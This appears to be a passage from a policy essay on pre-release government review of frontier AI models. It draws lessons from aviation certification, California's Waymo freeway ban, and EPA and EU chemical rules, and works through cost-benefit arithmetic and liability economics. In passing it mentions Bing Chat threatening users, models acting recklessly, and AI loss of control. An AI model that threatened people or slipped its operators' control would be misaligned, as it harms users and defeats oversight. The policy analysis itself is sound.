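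Developers will inevitably run many of the tests on their own AI models. That is reasonable for routine tests with agreed methods, but the regulator should do its own work on anything new, including the assumptions behind a safeguard. It should also require developers to report every significant change they make to a model after describing it, because a description that was accurate at first can be dangerously wrong six months later.

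The 737 MAX doesn't prove that aircraft certification fails in general. *Certified Safe* reports that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until the paper appeared in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the MAX crashes, which happened abroad, and predates the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people. The record is still extraordinary, but an AI regulator couldn't match it by copying the paperwork. Aviation engineers work with familiar materials and known types of failure, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and determine the cause.

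### California's permits for driverless cars

Ordinary cars don't need government approval before sale in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration looks for defects afterwards. For example, the agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

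California adds its own permits for driverless cars, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues in three stages:

| Permit | Who controls the car | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | The car's software, with a trained person ready to take over | Driver training and $5 million in insurance or a similar guarantee |
| Driverless testing | The car's software, with a remote operator in contact | Evidence that the car can handle the chosen roads and conditions, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
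| Deployment | The car's software, with members of the public on board | Evidence from testing that the car is ready for public use under stated conditions |

A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from California's Public Utilities Commission. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval to start in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

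The permits specify where and when a car may drive itself, so the DMV can ban one kind of driving and allow the rest, or suspend a permit completely. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise, three weeks after a Cruise taxi hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because officials hadn't initially seen video of the dragging.

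### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled about 3,800 vehicles. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

The repair didn't solve the problem. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 11, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways by changing the company's existing deployment permit, so the cars could stay on city streets.

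Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although California had no power to order that. It kept testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel, so its freeway driving had in effect gone back to the first stage. To resume freeway rides in California, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

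Waymo's overall safety figures are good. The company says its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Fortune reported in November that the analysis behind the 82% figure covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. That is a lot of evidence, but Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers it chose for comparison.

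Critics can make the same record look bad by counting crashes but ignoring miles driven. Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes recorded in California by November 19, according to *California to Waymo* (2026) in Land Line, a trucking publication. Waymo runs by far the largest driverless taxi service, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars.

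The 82% figure is also weak evidence about the problem that worried the DMV. It is an average over all of Waymo's driving, and the company says the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. Cars could drive past road workers for months without affecting the injury statistics, until one hit somebody. The DMV was right to act on near misses even though the average looked good.

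California is less cautious about AI models than about driverless cars. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Under that definition, the DMV would have had to ignore what happened in November. An AI regulator should collect reports of near misses and be able to suspend one use of a model, such as unsupervised internet access, while customers keep using it for other purposes.

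Testing driverless cars on public roads is a much less useful guide to testing AI for rare disasters. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the arithmetic used for AI tests that find no failures, even 270 million miles without a death would only show that a car's true rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million, barely better than average. Regulators can tolerate this uncertainty because one car can kill only the few people near it, and the company can then stop its other cars. They couldn't let the public use an AI model in order to find out whether it would help cause an epidemic.

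### A notice before making a new chemical

American chemical law is better than aviation law at turning a condition on one company into a rule for everyone. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that isn't on the national inventory.

Until 2016, the EPA's review of new chemicals worked much like deemed clearance. The EPA assessed about 20% of the chemicals in detail and dropped the other 80% from review, which let companies start selling them, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Congress then required the EPA to make a finding on the risk of every new chemical before it could go on the market, which gave the agency about five times as many findings to make.

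The EPA rarely says no. Of the 2,267 notices it had finished with between the 2016 reform and April 1, 2025, these were the results:

| Result | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Prohibited, or held back until the company provides more data | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

An appeals court later cancelled nine of the 23 orders in the third row. Some of the companies that withdrew may have expected a refusal, so the EPA probably keeps more chemicals off the market than that row suggests. But it controls chemicals mainly by approving them with conditions.

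Suppose a company wants to make a new solvent that is safe to handle with gloves but poisonous to fish. The EPA can issue an order that requires gloves and forbids releasing the solvent into rivers. The order binds only that company, so once the solvent is on the inventory, a competitor could make it without gloves and pour the waste into a river.

The EPA closes this gap with a *significant new use rule*. Anyone who wants to use the solvent outside the conditions must notify the EPA 90 days in advance and wait for a decision. A competitor that follows the same conditions doesn't need to notify the EPA. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) reported that the EPA proposed another group of these rules on November 2, 2026, with comments due a month later.

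This would work well for AI safeguards. When Anthropic built its new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, a regulator could have issued an order setting the level of protection required for that model. A rule could then have required every developer whose model had the same hacking skills to match that protection or submit an alternative for review. Developers with a better idea could still use it, and the first company to fix a problem wouldn't be at a disadvantage for long.

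### Why the 90 days often become a year

The EPA misses most of its deadlines. On May 28, 2026, it had 453 new chemicals under review, of which 416 were past the 90-day deadline and 307 had waited more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The council represents chemical companies and wants faster reviews, but the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) also describes a large backlog. It counted 571 pending submissions on June 1, including requests for exemptions, down from 584 in January.

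The EPA is responsible for only part of the delay. In April 2025, about a third of the pending notices were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The law allows extensions to 180 days, and companies often agree to wait longer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. They agree because refusing might lead the EPA to impose stricter conditions.

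Still, the EPA can't keep up. It completed 135 new-chemical cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 165 the year before, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. At that pace it would need more than three years to clear the 453 chemicals under review in May, even if no more arrived. Company fees cover only about a quarter of the programme's costs, according to the firm's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026). The EPA's power to charge those fees expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

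Companies now submit far fewer new chemicals. The EPA received 450 notices in 2017 and 192 in 2024. The council plausibly blames uncertainty about the reviews. But the sharpest fall, from 413 to 202, came in fiscal year 2019, which began on the day the standard fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000. Some companies probably hurried to file before the increase, so we can't tell from these figures how much innovation the slow reviews have prevented.

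Congress gave the EPA five times as many decisions to make without making sure it could handle them. An AI law could cause a similar backlog if it required a decision before release, instead of clearing a model automatically when the review deadline passed, and a model delayed by a year would be obsolete. Lawmakers would have to fund the reviewers first and keep the number of full reviews small.

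The EPA has a quicker route for small quantities. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can apply for an exemption, with a 30-day review. From the 2016 reform to April 2025, the EPA granted 79% of the exemption requests it closed, most of them for small quantities. A hosted AI model could have a similar route, with a short review before release to a few hundred identified customers and a full review before general release.

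### No data, no market

The European Union puts more of the burden on the company. Its chemicals regulation, REACH, which took effect in 2007, follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide safety data. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

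An American company that wants to make a new chemical must give the EPA the safety data it has, but it generally doesn't have to run tests before it files its notice. The GAO reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. EPA scientists often have to estimate a chemical's dangers from similar molecules. The EPA can demand tests, but that takes time and adds to the queue.

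The European rule is easier to enforce before a substance goes on sale, because officials can refuse a registration that lacks data without having to prove that the substance is dangerous. But the agency initially checks whether the file is complete, not whether the science is good, and it examines only some of the files closely afterwards. A company can therefore start selling a substance on the basis of poor studies.

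A sensible minimum for AI would be to bar developers from releasing a model without test results. A small agency could check within days whether a developer had run every required test, and reserve its experts for the models with worrying results. The agency would have to specify the tests in detail, because developers would otherwise have a reason to choose easy ones.

Chemical regulators have two advantages that AI regulators lack. The danger of most chemicals depends on the quantity, so a limit of one tonne or 10,000 kilograms limits the harm, whereas a leaked model can be copied a million times. Chemists can also often predict from a molecule's structure whether it will poison fish, but nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and reliably predict what the model will be able to do once a user gives it new tools.

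## How strict the review should be

A regulator that reviews AI models can mistakenly let a company release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. With a given set of tests, it can approve fewer dangerous models only by holding back more safe ones. Better tests reduce both kinds of mistake, but they take time and money.

Statisticians who design drug trials face the same trade-off. They usually allow an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it treats. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what that limit should be for 25 of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States, weighing the harm to patients from approving an ineffective drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one. The limit was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which at its most advanced stage kills about 99% of patients within five years,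 because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, stricter than usual. They also argue that a drug for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than one for 10,000, because a mistake would affect more people.

An AI regulator should vary its strictness in the same way. A model that might help someone start an epidemic needs a much stricter test than one that might write more convincing spam, and a release to 200 organisations needs less evidence than a release to the whole world.

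### Which mistake officials get blamed for

When the FDA approves a bad drug, the victims can be identified and newspapers write about them, but when it holds back a good one, people die without knowing that the drug could have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from a free-market foundation, concludes that the FDA therefore has an incentive to delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews tend to correct a mistaken approval, while a mistaken delay can last for years because nothing visibly goes wrong. Manufacturers could draw attention to such a delay, but they hesitate to antagonise the agency or alarm their investors, according to a Cato Institute article (2016).

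The FDA also faces pressure in the other direction. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as the agency's deadlines approach.

For AI, the pressure to approve may well be stronger. The developers are rich and well connected, and in 2026 the planned 90-day window for voluntary federal testing shrank to 30 days before it took effect. A regulator might also escape blame for a bad approval, because investigators often can't tell which AI model a hacker used. So an AI regulator would probably be too lenient until the first disaster and too strict after it. A standard written into law before that disaster would limit both errors.

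### When a review is worth the wait

The decision depends on how the losses from reviewing a model compare with the harm the review prevents. The public loses a benefit *B* for each of the *T* days that the review delays the release, and the tests cost *C*. If the model is safe, there is a chance *f* that the regulator wrongly blocks it, which causes a loss *L*. If the model is dangerous, there is a chance *s* that the reviewers find and fix the danger, which prevents a harm *H*.

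If the model is dangerous with probability *p*, the expected benefit of the review is *psH*. The model is safe with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is *BT* + *C* + (1 − *p*)*fL*. The review pays when

*psH* > *BT* + *C* + (1 − *p*)*fL*

Moving everything that contains *p* to the left and dividing gives the break-even probability:

*p* > (*BT* + *C* + *fL*) / (*sH* + *fL*)

The following numbers are illustrative and not estimates for any real model.

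| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| *B*, benefit lost per day | $20 million |
| *T*, days of delay | 30 |
| *C*, cost of the review | $10 million |
| *f*, chance of wrongly blocking a safe model | 0.05 |
| *L*, loss from wrongly blocking it | $1 billion |
| *s*, chance that the review finds and fixes a danger | 0.6 |
| *H*, harm from a dangerous model | $50 billion |

The delay costs $600 million, the tests $10 million and the risk of a wrongful block $50 million, for a total of $660 million. Dividing that by $30.05 billion gives about 2.2%, so the review is worthwhile if the model has more than about a one in 45 chance of being dangerous.

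| Change to the example | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| 60 days of delay | 4.2% |
| Review succeeds only 20% of the time | 6.6% |
| Both of these | 12.5% |
| Harm of $5 billion | 21.6% |
| Harm of $1 trillion | 0.11% |

Delay makes up 91% of the cost in the original example, so it would be foolish to save money on staff if that slows the review. A regulator that could finish a week sooner by spending another $100 million should do so, because a week of delay costs $140 million. It can also shorten the delay by starting its tests while the developer is still running its own, since *T* counts only the days the review adds.

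A longer review is worthwhile only if it is much more likely to succeed. If the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a second month must raise the review's chance of success from 60% to at least 84%.

The same numbers support giving every model a short test and only some a full review. Suppose companies want to release 100 models, one of which is dangerous. Full reviews of all 100 would cost about $36 billion more than they were worth. Now suppose a three-day test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and only the flagged models get a full review. About 11 models would get a full review, and the expected gain, after subtracting the cost of delaying all 100 by three days, would be about $14 billion. Even if the short test caught only half of the dangerous models, the expected gain would be about $2 billion.

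### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats $50 billion of repairable damage as equal to an epidemic that costs the same amount. A regulator should want a bigger margin than the break-even figure provides when it can't undo a mistake.

It also leaves out some harms of waiting. Hospitals can't use a delayed model to find flaws in their software, while criminals may already be attacking those hospitals with a different model. The regulator can reduce this harm by letting defenders use the model during the review. Even *Out of Control*, which strongly opposes approval regulation, describes early access for defenders as reasonable.

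But developers who expect a review will test more carefully and drop some bad models before submitting them, as drug companies do. This may do more good than anything the reviewers find themselves, but the calculation leaves it out.

The biggest problem is that nobody knows *p*. Kaminski warns in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that this kind of regulation handles hard-to-quantify harms badly and can make policy choices look like technical ones. An official could easily pick a value of *p* that gives the answer the minister wants. The formula is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Someone who accepts the costs above but still opposes the review must think that the danger is less than 2.2% likely, that the tests don't work, or that the harm would be far below $50 billion.

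### Why lawsuits are not enough

A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to be careful even without a regulator. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four things that determine whether lawsuits or regulation work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

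Lawsuits work well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because they can then choose the cheapest precautions. AI developers know their own models best, but government specialists know more about weapons and what attackers are trying to do, and some dangers surprise everyone. This condition therefore favours lawsuits for everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, and regulation for weapons risks.

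Developers may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause, which clearly favours regulation. In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) explains that companies that couldn't pay for the damage in full take too many risks and too few precautions. Economists call such companies *judgment-proof*. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion plans a release with a 2% chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $200 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected harm.

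Insurance could narrow this gap. An insurer that had to cover the full $50 billion would charge about $1 billion for the risk, and much less if the developer added the safeguard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the law would have to make the insurance compulsory, because a company without enough assets to pay the damages has no reason to buy it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules like those for nuclear power, under which a developer would have to pay even if it wasn't at fault, but only up to a cap that keeps the risk insurable. Setting the premium would be difficult because AI models haven't caused enough disasters for insurers to calculate it from past losses. An insurer would therefore need much the same tests as a regulator.

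Many victims would also never sue, because they couldn't identify the responsible company. A hospital may not know that its attacker used AI, let alone whose. By Shavell's reasoning, if victims can identify the company only one time in ten, courts have to award ten times the harm to give companies the same incentive as if they were always identified. Companies are even less likely to be able to pay damages that large.

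Lawsuits usually cost less to run than regulation, because nobody spends anything on them until harm occurs, while a regulator has to examine safe products too. The difference matters less for frontier models because there are so few of them. Lawsuits are also expensive when they do happen. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

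Some scholars still want to rely mainly on courts to manage AI risks. *Certified Safe* questions whether courts can do this, because AI's dangers are so hard to predict, but it refers readers to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants tort law at the centre of AI policy. Weil suggests extra damages for small accidents that could have been catastrophes, and the Hugging Face break-in might have qualified. This is a clever way to punish a developer while it can still pay, but it works only if someone notices the accident and sues.

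Lawsuits and regulation can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) found that neither reduces risk enough alone, because regulators know too little and companies may never have to pay for the harm they cause. A developer that passes a review should therefore remain liable for harm caused by its model. Otherwise it would have little reason to fix a danger it knew about but the reviewers missed.

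### Announcing the standard in advance

A regulator's strictness also affects how much testing companies do. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, studied this with a mathematical model of a company and a regulator. They assume that:

- the company pays for the research, and both sides see every result
- the company gains the same amount from approval whether its product is good or bad
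- the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one, but pays nothing for the research
- approval is final, and both sides prefer to get benefits sooner

Each test result raises or lowers the probability that the product is good. The company keeps testing until this probability reaches the regulator's standard or falls so low that more tests aren't worth paying for. If the regulator had to decide immediately, it would approve whenever the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm. For an AI model that would bring $1 billion in benefits if safe and cause $50 billion in harm if dangerous, the regulator would need to be at least 98% sure that the model was safe.

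A regulator that can always ask for more evidence sets a higher standard than that, partly because it doesn't pay for the tests. The company then gives up earlier when results are disappointing, and abandons some products that further tests would have shown to be good. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides do better if the regulator commits beforehand to a slightly lower standard. The regulator loses almost nothing by lowering the standard a little, and gains because the company is willing to test for longer.

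They also consider a weaker regulator, which gets a single request from the company and has to accept or refuse it. If research is free and delay does no harm, this regulator approves too many bad products, while one that commits to a standard makes no mistakes. If research is expensive enough or delay does enough harm, the weaker regulator can be better for society, because the one that commits to a standard ignores the company's costs and rejects too many products.

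This is a good argument for publishing the pass mark before developers begin their tests, which the White House had not done for its voluntary framework by mid-October 2026. It is a weaker argument for leniency towards AI, because an abandoned product can't hurt anyone in the mathematical model, while an AI developer can keep using an unreleased model internally. Developers can also hide bad results. Approval is final only for open-weight models. A later paper, *Regulation with Experimentation* by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, studies products that stay under observation after release and leave the market if enough bad news arrives, which is closer to how a regulator could treat a hosted model.

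### Waiting when a mistake is permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like AI. In their model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and these do more damage as the technology improves. If the disaster comes, some industries can't switch back to the old one. Nobody knows whether it will come, but each year without one makes it less likely.

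In one worked example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear, and there is a 50% chance that an industry can't switch back. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%. The best policy in this example is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

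Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because the possible damage grows along with the technology. Also, when the long-term benefits are huge, a delay of a few years takes away only a small part of them. Private companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes on using the technology and temporary bans in the most dangerous industries.

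Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody knows the right values to put into their model, so the 40 years are not a forecast. They also assume that society learns just as fast whether or not anyone uses the technology, which fits AI poorly, since developers learned about their models' recklessness in 2026 by running them. The economy in their model has no foreign rivals.

The economic model's reason for waiting is more useful than its estimate of how many years to wait. In the model, waiting makes sense only because some industries may be unable to switch back after a disaster. If all of them could, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. This is a further reason to review open-weight models for longer than hosted ones, because a developer can't withdraw weights after releasing them.

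### Would review protect the biggest companies?

A $10 million review would add 1% to a $1 billion development budget but 10% to a $100 million one. A large company can also more easily survive a month without sales from its new model. As a result, some small companies would never apply. Carpenter and Ting (2007) point out that companies decide which products to submit by anticipating what the regulator will do, and that the regulator's mistakes depend partly on those decisions. If a start-up drops a good model because it expects a refusal, the loss won't appear in any count of refusals.

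Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, though. The threat of a lawsuit does least to deter start-ups with few assets, so an exemption would leave them with almost no reason to be careful. The short screening test and a fee based on company size would avoid most of the unfairness.

### Would America lose ground to China?

Castro argued in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (May 2026) that American companies would bear the cost of reviews while other countries kept producing frontier models that anyone could download.

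The delay itself would do limited damage to an American lead. If the lead is six months, a 30-day review reduces it to five. Reviewing the next model doesn't reduce it to four, because the developer can work on that model while the first is under review, although lost sales may leave it with less money to do so. Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. With the illustrative numbers above, five years of delay would cost $36.5 billion, more than the review could save even if the model were certain to be dangerous. But the American AI Security Act would allow 60 days at most.

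Castro's argument about foreign open-weight models is stronger. Suppose a dangerous American model would do its $50 billion of harm evenly over a year, and a Chinese company will publish an equally dangerous model after three months. Reviewing the American model can then prevent only $12.5 billion of harm, and the break-even probability rises from 2.2% to 8.7%.

Castro would prefer more money for CAISI's voluntary tests and a serious effort to improve cybersecurity. The government should do both, but neither replaces a legal requirement, because a developer with something to hide can turn down a voluntary test. China already makes its companies wait for officials to check a chatbot before they release it to the public, although the officials mostly check for other things.

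### False reassurance

People may trust an approved model too much. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) argue that approval rules make companies reveal more about their products, and that this affects how confident consumers are in a product before trying it. That confidence helps only if it is justified, and tests of AI models miss a lot.

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous and a review fixes 60% of those, so that 2% of the models on sale are still dangerous. The benefit would disappear if hospitals relaxed their own precautions so much that each dangerous model did two and a half times as much damage. The regulator can make this less likely by listing what it tested and what it didn't, instead of calling a model safe. A certificate that covered hacking but not biology, for example, should state that on its first line.

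### Acting on weak evidence

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill on AI, and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a disaster from highly advanced AI, because there are no past cases to learn from. If they are right, a regulator can't know how likely loss of control is, and it could impose large costs to prevent something that would never have happened.

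*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* replies that demanding strong evidence first can prevent anyone from collecting it. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A record without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and nine successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 28%.

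The paper also points out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests called for more research in order to delay regulation. This is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show that any particular request for evidence is dishonest. Its better argument is that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban on releasing certain models, but is a bad reason to postpone a rule that makes developers test their models, keep records and report what they find, because such a rule produces the missing evidence.

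Rules of the second kind also cost much less, because they don't have to delay or block releases. Suppose a testing requirement cost $10 million, caused no delays or wrongful blocks, and led to a fix for only one in 20 dangerous models. It would pay for itself if 0.4% of models were dangerous.

The evidence is weakest for loss of control, so a legislature could require tests now and wait for the results before giving officials the power to block a hosted model's release.

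Those results would slowly give the regulator an estimate of *p*. Even with perfect tests, the regulator would have to test about 137 models in a row without finding a dangerous one before it could be reasonably confident that *p* was below 2.2%. By then, the newest models would be far more capable than the first ones it had tested.
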